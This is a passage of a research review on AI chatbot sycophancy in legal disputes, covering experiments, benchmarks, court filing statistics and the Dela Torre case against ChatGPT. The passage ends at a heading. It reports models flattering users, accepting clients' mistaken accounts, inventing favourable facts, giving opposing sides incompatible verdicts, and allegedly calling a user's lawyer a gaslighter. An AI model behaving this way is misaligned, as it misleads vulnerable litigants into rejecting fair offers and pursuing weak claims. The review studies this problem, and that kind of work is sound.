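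Other evidence suggests that people don't allow enough for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the agreeable replies made them more convinced they were right by about the same amount under either label. People can therefore distrust AI in general without correcting for its bias. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the validating assistant as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. According to *Technological folie à deux*, users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

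Open flattery seems easier to notice than a slanted assessment. Sun and Wang (2025) varied friendliness and sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. When an assistant was already friendly, adding sycophancy made it seem less authentic, and people trusted it less. But in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun explains that people may find an assistant more authentic when it moves its opinion towards theirs in a neutral tone. A tenant might dismiss "What a brilliant argument!" and still believe a sober paragraph concluding that her position is well supported.

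First-time litigants are poorly placed to correct for an assistant's flattery. A tenant who asks an assistant about recipes and spreadsheets every day can often see whether those answers were right, but she has never compared its legal forecasts with a judge's decision, and her own dispute will give her one comparison at most. She may also not know enough law to notice a missing argument. If people in disputes expect bias in their opponents but think themselves immune, as Babcock and colleagues found, she may well assume that a chatbot has flattered her landlord but given her an honest opinion. An insurer that compares an assistant's forecasts with hundreds of results could learn how much to correct them.

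### Which assistants people prefer

People in these experiments preferred agreeable assistants, so developers may have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were more likely to return to the assistant that gave them. When participants discussed their own quarrels, they also rated the agreeable assistant's competence and integrity more highly. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose validating assistants over disagreeable ones.

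However, people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' if people prefer agreement to disagreement but already find ordinary chatbots agreeable enough. A tenant's choice may be closer to the one in Cheng and colleagues' study if one assistant tells her that her claim is strong and another that it is weak, because she is then comparing agreement with disagreement.

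Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. But every model, including Claude Fable 5.1, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, scored roughly zero on the Pander Score, which measures how far a model's expressed belief follows the user's. The two measures can differ because a model may keep to its own verdict and still list more of the user's arguments than the other side's. Rathje and colleagues' findings on one-sided facts suggest that such lists could affect users' judgement even when the verdict is fair.

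Regular use may also change how people respond to human advisers. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of them over three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). They studied close relationships, not professional advice. If the effect extends to lawyers, a client used to an agreeable chatbot may find it harder to listen to a lawyer who tells her to settle.

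### AI advice in negotiations

None of these experiments measured whether people in a legal dispute settle. Researchers have begun to test AI assistance in other kinds of bargaining, but have mostly studied how to create better deals. The two 2026 experiments described below did not vary how much the assistant flattered its user.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what the chips were worth to them, and well-chosen trades could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model. In one game the assistant suggested offers, in another it commented on offers the player had drafted, and in the third it could trade on the player's behalf.

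The largest share of players (44%) preferred to receive suggestions, and only 19% preferred to let the assistant trade for them. Yet groups made significantly larger total gains only when the assistant could trade for them. Its proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players who received suggestions or comments often changed or ignored them. This suggests that people filter advice before they act on it, which could weaken an assistant's effect on a tenant's demands, whether it flatters her or candidly tells her to accept $1,000.

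An assistant that negotiates directly might settle more readily than the person it represents. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite research in which models bargaining with people tended to accept trades when a human would have held out. Such an assistant could flatter its user in conversation and still concede too much in the negotiation.

In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. For half of the pairs, GPT-4.1 stepped in after they had had the chance to reach a deal. It interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. People could be franker at this stage because the price was already fixed. For example, a buyer could reveal an urgent deadline without having to pay more. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the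 time, and people who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not.

The assistant in that experiment worked for both parties, so it took input from both sides and had no single user to please. But it stepped in only after a pair had agreed on something, so it didn't help the 25 participants who never reached an agreement. Those participants were the most like a tenant and a landlord heading to court.

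## Tests of how models handle a client's side of the story

Researchers can also test an assistant's advice without recruiting anyone to read it. They give a model a client's account of a dispute, then compare its answer with a court's decision or with the answer it gives the other party. They know what the client's account gets wrong because they write it themselves. Such a test can show whether the advice is slanted, but not whether anyone would believe it or act on it. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot, for example, gave slanted arguments, but people still chose more accurately after talking to it.

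### Clients who believe their own account

A client's first meeting with a lawyer is a good place to look for one-sided accounts, because clients often leave things out or misunderstand the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 published court opinions, 264 from Chinese courts and 197 from American federal courts, into simulated first meetings. In each case, the client was a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected. Legal experts wrote every important fact twice, once as the client believed it and once as the court found it. Each case has 12 such pairs on average, and the court rejected or corrected the client's version in about 69% of pairs.

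One model plays the client and knows only the client's version of events. The model under test plays the lawyer. It starts with the client's opening statement, can ask questions for up to ten turns, and then writes a memo about the case. A panel of other models scores the memo against the court's version.

Fact coverage is the share of facts that the memo discusses, in either version. Fact resolution is the share that it gets right, which for a disputed fact means correcting the client's belief or pointing out that the evidence doesn't support it. The legal reasoning score is the average of fact resolution and a score for addressing the legal issues that the experts listed. The table shows six of the 26 models. Its fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

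| | Facts covered | Facts resolved | Share of covered facts resolved | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 70% | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 71% | 0.472 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 73% | 0.440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 66% | 0.418 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 55% | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.671 | 0.377 | 56% | 0.272 |

GPT-5.5 had the best legal reasoning score of the 26 models tested. It also led in resolving facts because it found more of them, although Claude Opus 4.7 got a slightly larger share of the facts in its memos right. The newest of these models date from spring 2026, and developers have since released others, including Claude Fable 5.

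As a baseline, a memo that repeated the client's whole account would cover every fact and resolve about 31% of them correctly, because the court accepted the client's version of that share. GPT-5.5 did much better, and must have corrected nearly four in ten of the client's rejected beliefs at a minimum. But its memos still stated about a quarter of all the facts incorrectly.

The researchers told every model to treat the client's account as a belief rather than established truth, and to watch for inconsistencies. Few people give their assistant such instructions, so these models may correct users less often in everyday use.

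### What high coverage and low resolution can mean

When a model discusses a fact but keeps the client's version of it, sycophancy is one likely explanation. In one of the benchmark's cases, a client believed their employer had underpaid their bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the lawyer, asked about the contract, the bonus rules, the job change and the salary records. Its memo covered 95% of the facts, and all its factual claims had support, but it resolved only 10% of the facts and none of the legal issues.

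To win, the client had to show that the employer had promised a bonus, that the job title determined its size, and that this employer owed it, since an affiliated company had later taken over the employment. The model instead accepted that the client was owed money. It treated a figure on a payslip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged the debt, and spent much of the memo on deadlines and preserving evidence. The claim would probably have failed, but a client who trusted the memo might well turn down a modest offer. A check for invented facts would not have found anything wrong with the memo.

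Low resolution can also have more ordinary causes. GPT-5.5 asked only 57.6% of the questions that the experts thought necessary, and a model that doesn't ask whether a bonus policy exists can't correct the client about it. A model may also have the facts but reason badly about the law. Across the 26 models, scores for gathering information and for legal reasoning had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that general ability explains much of the difference between models.

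The choice of clients makes these causes harder to separate. Because every client was at least partly wrong, a model that merely accepted what clients said would appear to take their side. Adding clients who wrongly thought a good claim was hopeless would help, because such a model would agree with their pessimism, while one that tends to encourage users would not.

Another case contains errors that sycophancy can't explain. A Chinese factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital, before anyone had assessed his disability. He didn't know that the factory had applied the day before for official recognition of the injury. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him. An appeal court did set it aside, but for gross unfairness.

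Olmo-3-32B-Think, one of the weaker models, adopted the worker's theory of invalidity, as a sycophantic adviser would. But it also hurt the client by misstating the settlement as 40,000 yuan, which made the factory look ten times more generous, and by missing the sequence of events that made the worker's case strong.

Legal experts checked 422 of the panel's scoring decisions and agreed with 95.5% of them. However, they checked the scores for questions and legal issues, but not the fact scores, which are the main evidence for sycophancy.

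### Deferential and guarded clients

The researchers ran each case with four kinds of client. Cooperative clients answer clearly, and adversarial ones interrupt and push their own view. Dependent clients are anxious, know no law and ask the lawyer what to do. Withdrawn clients distrust the lawyer and say as little as possible. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference.

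This is a bad sign for people without a lawyer, many of whom probably resemble the dependent client, though it is less clear that sycophancy is to blame. Zhang, Shi and colleagues found that models sometimes looked for legal support for whatever a dependent client seemed to want. But the drop was mainly in how many facts the models gathered and in the analysis that relied on those facts, so missing facts may explain more of it than extra agreement does.

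Models sometimes filled in facts that withdrawn clients left out. One client complained that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client avoided saying whether the post had hidden the child's face or whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favour, writing that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the allegation was false. It then set out a plan to seek an apology and damages. If a tenant said as little about a carpet stain, an assistant might assume that it was there when she moved in.

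### Sad users, warm models and confident wording

People in disputes are often upset, and some sound very certain. Two studies show that these differences in tone can change a model's answers even when the facts stay the same.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an early version of their warmth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models from 2024 on the results. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to about 12 when they also expressed an emotion.

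Users' sadness nearly doubled the difference in errors between the warm and original models, while anger had no significant effect. Deference to the model narrowed the difference slightly, which is another reason to doubt that flattery explains the poor results with dependent clients. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to give colder replies, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so warmth, rather than retraining in general, seems to have caused the extra errors. The questions had known answers and didn't concern the law, but a tenant who is miserable about losing her deposit and wrongly sure of her rights would give a warm model both cues that made it less accurate.

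*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) added short remarks to questions about Reddit quarrels, debate topics and the quality of written answers. Each remark favoured or opposed a particular answer, with certainty ranging from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". On the Reddit quarrels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 1.3 times as likely to give an answer when the remark favoured it as when the remark opposed it, and Mistral Large 3 was about 3.3 times as likely.

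The six models generally agreed more when the user sounded more certain, although Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view on debate topics. If this holds for legal advice, litigants who overrate their chances would get the most agreement, because they are likely to sound the most certain. But each model had to answer with a single word or letter, so the test doesn't show how much a full page of advice would shift. An instruction not to be sycophantic made some models worse. It was much more effective to have the models work through what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite.

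### Practising for a hearing

A litigant can also ask an assistant to challenge her case. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether models could prepare lawyers for US Supreme Court arguments by playing the justices. They used transcripts from 62 cases argued in 2024 and five models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test for sycophancy, they edited some transcripts so that the lawyer behaved in ways a real justice would object to.

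Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues report in *Facts & Fictions* that even the best simulated justices objected less than 40% of the time when the lawyer broke courtroom decorum. They objected less than 10% of the time when the lawyer made provocative political remarks or began arguing for the other side. A person who practised only with such a model could become overconfident.

Part of this failure may not be sycophancy. A lawyer who suddenly argues for the opponent isn't expressing a view the model could flatter, so the model may have lost track of the argument. The models were also quite good at finding weaknesses. Most caught more than 80% of the errors in seven of ten categories of faulty reasoning, and they raised more than 60% of the legal issues that the real justices had raised, at least in broad terms. For the finer details of those issues, the best model reached only 41%. A tenant who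 would otherwise prepare alone could still learn a good deal from the weaknesses the models find.

### The same dispute from both sides

An assistant that favours its user will probably contradict itself when the other party asks about the same dispute. Klem and Peters (2026) tested models for this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 everyday quarrels from Reddit and a test adapted from the benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025). They gave each model one person's account and then a version from the other person's point of view, and asked each time whether the writer was at fault.

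They did this through the consumer apps and the programming interfaces that developers use. The table shows how often each model cleared both people.

| | Consumer app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

For comparison, a deliberately sycophantic chatbot persona in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cleared both sides in 63% of 1,591 similar pairs.

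Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface, perhaps because developers give their apps extra instructions to be friendly, though Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested most of their models through programming interfaces, so a client who used the app might get noticeably different advice.

A model can clear both people without contradicting itself, since it's possible that neither behaved badly. Chances of winning are a stricter test, because the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, took part in 60 policy debates. Both models in each debate privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches.

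The models' average estimate of their chance of winning was 73% after the opening speeches and rose to 83% by the end, even though each model had by then read its opponent's arguments. In 62% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64% to 75%. When the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

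If the builder and the homeowner each accepted an assistant's estimate that they had a 73% chance of winning, she would put her chance at 73% and he would put it at 27%. That 46-point gap is well over the 30 points at which their settlement range disappears.

But the debates differ from legal advice because the models were judging their own performance, on topics with no court record or governing law to consult. An assistant that answers the builder's questions isn't competing with anyone, although it comes closer once it has drafted her demand letter. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. Prasad and Nguyen's own results make it plausible that assistants would give opposing litigants incompatible odds. To establish that, researchers would have to ask assistants for each side's chances and likely damages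 on identical facts.

A model's role may matter as well. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT acted as the judge in a criminal appeal, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had little effect on its decisions. Human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. A model acting as a judge has no client to please, so it may be less biased than the same model advising one side.

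### How accurately anyone can forecast a case

Even an unbiased assistant could give a tenant a poor forecast, because many cases are hard to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty using 102,721 American civil cases. They trained a system on the older cases and tested it on the newer ones. At each new filing, it predicted from the record so far whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61% of the time, whereas always predicting a settlement would have been right 45% of the time.

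When the system gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. A language model extracted information from the filings, but a conventional statistical model made the forecasts. The results therefore show how predictable cases are rather than how well ChatGPT or Claude would predict them. A chatbot may be less well calibrated because it usually has only the user's account. Prasad and Nguyen also cite research in which preference training worsened the calibration of the probabilities models assign internally to possible answers. Other work they cite found that, on factual questions, the confidence models stated in words was more reliable than those probabilities.

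These percentages count settlement as a separate outcome, so they can't be read directly as chances of winning at a hearing. A plaintiff with an excellent claim may get a low probability of winning because the defendant is likely to settle. Across the sample, plaintiffs won 22% of cases, lost 44% and settled 34%, with dismissals counted as losses.

Adding details about the facts, similar past cases, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for fairly clear cases, but didn't make them more accurate for the most uncertain ones. In such an uncertain case, a candid assistant might have to tell both the builder and the homeowner that each has a roughly even chance of winning. That may disappoint them both, but if they believed it, they would still have a $30,000 range in which to settle.

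## Court records since chatbots became common

Many more people have sued without a lawyer in American federal courts since 2023. If flattering assistants had made these people overconfident, their claims might also be weaker and settle less often. The records so far show little sign of either, but they omit most of what happens in a dispute before anyone sues.

### The rise in self-representation

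Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of these cases had a party without a lawyer (a pro se litigant). The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year ending September 2023, but rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases reached 41,490 in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before chatbots. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall.

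Nearly all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs, who choose whether to go to court. The number of cases with only a self-represented plaintiff almost doubled, from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The growth was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mainly needs to write a clear account of what happened. Numbers hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which need more specialised work.

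Self-represented cases now involve more paperwork too. In the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (the court's record of filings and orders) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before chatbots. Because there were also more cases, the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. Entries per case also rose by 23% when the parties had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI as well.

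### Whether chatbots caused the rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved a cause, because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no unaffected litigants for comparison. They also ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably has too few by people without lawyers.

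Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises this evidence, partly because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not cover legal text and because such tools often flag human writing by mistake. False alarms don't seem to be a serious problem here, since there was only one in the first 800 complaints. But the detector can't show whether someone would have sued without AI. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said that nobody has been able to answer that question.

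In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners generally have little access to chatbots, and they filed about nine in ten of their petitions without a lawyer throughout the period. The researchers compared the change in self-representation among other litigants with the change among prisoners in the same 89 federal districts. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in how a court keeps its records.

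Relative to prisoner petitions, self-representation had risen by an estimated 0.3 percentage points by fiscal 2023, 1.5 by 2024 and 6.6 by 2025. Most of the rise came in the last year, as ChatGPT's weekly users grew to around 490 million. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for a slight upward trend that began before chatbots, the 2025 estimate fell to 5.7 points. All three researchers work for an AI company, but the court data are public.

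The 6.6-point figure is larger than the rise of about 5 points among ordinary litigants because self-representation among prisoners fell a little. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because around 90% of them already represent themselves, so that share can't rise much. The method also can't remove influences that mainly affect people outside prison.

Georgetown Law suggests two such influences, growing household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people. Debt doesn't fit the records very well, because people who fall behind on their debts tend to be sued, and the growth was among plaintiffs. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The federal retreat is harder to rule out, because it could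 have led more people to bring their own civil rights cases, but it happened in 2025 and can't explain the increase in 2024. Chatbots therefore probably account for a good part of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much.

### What happened to the new cases

If chatbots simply led to more impasses, we would expect a smaller share of the new cases to settle. Shah and Levy compared how self-represented cases ended before and after chatbots became available, counting only those that ended within 180 days.

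| Outcome within 180 days | Before chatbots | Since chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Settlements rose slightly. Excluding dismissals, about half of cases ended in settlement before chatbots became common, and a little over 60% have since. The share of all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days barely changed, so there is no obvious sign of delay.

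These figures are some evidence against a large rise in impasse, but they leave out cases that took longer than 180 days. Before chatbots, about 2,000 of the roughly 5,800 self-represented cases filed each quarter ended within that time. The table covers only about a third of cases, and parties who refuse to compromise are more likely to be in the other two-thirds. Shah and Levy had good reason to use a short period, since many recent cases are still open and counting every case that had ended so far would have made recent cases look misleadingly quick.

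The records also leave out disputes that settled before anyone sued, so the settlement rate in court could rise even as fewer disputes settled overall. Suppose that 80 out of 100 disputes used to settle before a lawsuit, and 20% of the other 20 settled in court, for a total of 84. If assistants made people less willing to compromise, perhaps only 70 would settle before a lawsuit. Even if 23% of the other 30 then settled in court, the total would fall to about 77.

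Defendants may also now have more reason to settle. If a builder uses AI to file one motion after another, the homeowner has to pay a lawyer to answer them all. If that raises his trial costs from $15,000 to $25,000, the most he would pay to settle rises from $65,000 to $75,000. That increase could offset some of the inflation in the builder's estimate of her case, at the homeowner's expense.

### Complaints that look AI-written

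Averages for all self-represented cases could hide what happens to people who use AI. Cohen-Sasson therefore tried to identify complaints by people who used AI among 12,842 that self-represented plaintiffs filed between 2018 and 2025. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a broad category of other cases under federal statutes.

The method scores each complaint on three features of AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints with a high combined score. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that scored as high. After this subtraction, the flagged share was 13.9% among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without using a court's standard form. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints of this kind that were filed after ChatGPT's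 release, in cases that had ended.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but they did worse. Chance would not easily explain the differences in dismissal and early ending. The win rates are weak evidence because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won about three of them. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

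Timing may account for part of the difference. Flagged complaints became more common each year, so they are probably more recent on average than unflagged ones. Recent cases that have already ended are likely to have ended early, often by dismissal. On the other hand, the flag is only a proxy for AI use. Some flagged plaintiffs wrote their own complaints, and some unflagged ones used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft. These errors would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

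These results are compatible with the small change in dismissals that Shah and Levy found. If 13.9% of complaints are dismissed at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point. Outcomes for all self-represented litigants could therefore look stable even if AI users were bringing weaker cases.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the poor results. AI may add citations without improving the facts a plaintiff needs to allege, or it may let people file weak cases that once weren't worth the effort. Sycophancy could also persuade people that a weak claim is a good one. In an interview with Law360 Pulse, Cohen-Sasson said AI removes two filters: the work of drafting a complaint and the lawyer who warns a client that the case is weak. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not compare how often flagged and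 unflagged cases settled.

About 79% of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of unflagged ones. This difference is consistent with both the drafting explanation and sycophancy, because newcomers gain the most from help with writing and have no earlier cases against which to check an assistant's forecast.

There is less evidence that people in general are going without lawyers they would otherwise have hired. Zhang and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. Many of the new plaintiffs may not have had a lawyer to warn them anyway.

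### British employment disputes

British employment statistics cover the stage before a legal claim, which American court records miss. Before most workers can bring a claim against an employer, they must notify Acas, a public service that offers to help the two sides reach an agreement. Individual workers sent 39,822 notifications in January to March 2026, up 25% from 31,893 a year earlier.

Settlement has roughly kept pace so far. Of the disputes that workers brought to Acas in the last quarter of 2025, 68% had not become tribunal claims, compared with 69% a year before. Acas settled 3,624 disputes, up from 2,927, but that is only about a tenth of all notifications. In the rest of the 68%, the two sides may have settled privately, or the worker may have given up or not yet filed a claim.

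Of the disputes that became claims and ended in early 2026, 80% ended without a hearing, up from 77%. Some of these ended because the worker withdrew. Acas conciliators settled about 55% of the claims that ended in each period, as calculated from Acas figures. So settlement did not clearly fall at this stage either.

The tribunals' growing backlog makes these figures less reassuring. Ministry of Justice data, summarised in Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics*, show that new claims by individuals rose 39% in 2025/26, while tribunals completed 12% fewer, so many of the newest claims have no outcome yet. But Acas's count of claim forms was 12% lower in early 2026 than a year before. If overloaded tribunals are slow to pass forms on, Acas may be wrongly counting some disputes as having avoided a tribunal.

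The law firm DAC Beachcroft says cases have become less likely to settle, and it attributes this to a backlog at Acas, not to workers' beliefs. The Acas figures don't show such a fall, but a delay could reduce settlements without anyone becoming more optimistic. didlaw's *Employment tribunal claims are rising rapidly* summarises minutes of a tribunal user group that link AI use by people without lawyers to overly complex claims and responses. A longer claim costs the employer more to answer, whatever the worker thinks of her chances.

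### Australia's workplace tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission hears disputes over dismissal and pay. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost exactly as many as in the whole previous year, which was a record. The commission expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but the commission's *President's statement* says they stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular.

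*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports preliminary findings that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal-related cases use AI to prepare their claims, which is more direct evidence of AI use than the American records provide. Dynamic Business reports the commission's rough calculation that the share of dismissed employees who contested their dismissal rose from 75.6% to 84.4% in a year.

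Such a rise may come from people learning about their rights from an assistant. The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said it is "a win in terms of access to justice" when a dismissed worker can use a tool to learn within minutes that the commission exists and that they have 21 days to apply (iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*). He was less sure of the benefit when a tool invents facts to support a weak claim.

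Some claims appear to be weak or in the wrong category. Dynamic Business reports that most people who bring one common type of dismissal claim haven't worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and that many seem to be relabelling an unfair dismissal claim to avoid the minimum service requirement. An assistant that looks for any possible claim could encourage this even if it never overstated the user's chances of winning.

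The Fair Work Commission is also testing a scheme in which its staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days and try to resolve the dispute informally. The commission says early results indicate that many cases can end quickly this way. No settlement rate has been published, but the early results suggest that many of these applicants are willing to compromise once a neutral person contacts them.

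The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. The tenancy tribunal is a closer match for a deposit dispute than a federal court, but a rise in claims there would still not show what tenants believed about their chances.

### Telling cheaper drafting from inflated confidence

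Easier drafting and inflated confidence both lead more people to sue, so the rise in filings alone is not enough to tell which is responsible. Their effects should differ where drafting was already easy, as in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and a claim is a one-page form. AI saves plaintiffs little work there, but an assistant that made people overconfident should still lead more of them to file. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in those courts.

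This is probably the best evidence in the records that ease of drafting matters more than confidence. The increase in docket entries is also consistent with this, since it occurred almost entirely in simpler kinds of cases. But California is one state, and chatbots could have had opposite effects on its small-claims courts, for instance by encouraging some people to file while helping others settle with a good letter. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and there is not yet a study of them comparable to those of federal courts.

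A fall in the quality of claims would be less informative, because both explanations predict it. As in the builder's case, lower costs make weaker claims worth bringing, and inflated estimates make them look stronger than they are. The evidence for lower quality is also mixed. Flagged complaints did worse than unflagged ones, but Georgetown Law notes that self-represented litigants as a group now lose less often and settle more often than they did before ChatGPT.

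Plaintiffs' win rate at trial could be more revealing, since it should fall if assistants inflate plaintiffs' estimates more than defendants'. The American studies can't test this yet because few cases reach trial within 180 days and there are too few judgments on flagged complaints. Even a clear fall in the win rate would be hard to interpret if cheaper drafting had also brought weaker claims to court.

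Comparing plaintiffs' forecasts with their trial results would be a sharper test of whether AI lowers their costs or inflates their estimates. In the earlier model of the builder's dispute, plaintiffs who went to trial overrated their chances by about 19 percentage points on average, even without any bias, because optimists are less likely to settle. If AI cut the plaintiff's costs to $5,000, the average overestimate would fall to about 15 points, because plaintiffs who were only slightly too optimistic would also go to trial. If an assistant instead inflated the plaintiff's estimate by 10 points, the average overestimate would rise to about 25 points.

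Court databases don't record litigants' forecasts, but rejected offers could partly substitute for them, as they did in the study of California verdicts. If plaintiffs have become more overconfident, their trial awards should fall further below the offers they refused than similar plaintiffs' awards did before chatbots became common. Insurers and large landlords may already have the records to check this, because they track their offers and the courts' later awards.

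## Case reports: the Dela Torre dispute and lawyers' accounts

Reports of individual disputes sometimes show what an assistant told a litigant or why she turned down an offer, which court databases don't record. However, these reports usually come from people who favor one side. The most detailed one concerns Graciela Dela Torre, whose disability insurer is suing OpenAI over the help ChatGPT gave her.

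### The settlement and the attempt to undo it

Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and had disability cover through her job. In 2019 the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 after deciding that she was no longer disabled, and she sued a year later. They settled on 2 January 2024. The insurer paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

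In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that a year later, on 3 January 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied four days later that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. She then allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he was, because his reply invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction.

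She dismissed her lawyers, and on 22 January she filed a motion to reopen the case, arguing that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned of some terms only afterwards. The court refused on 13 February. In the passage Nippon quotes, the judge wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She had sued two other companies the day before the ruling, and in March she added Nippon to that case. By Nippon's count, she made 30 more filings in the first case and nearly 60 in the second. Nippon says that responding to her has cost it about $300,000.

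### What is on record and what Nippon alleges

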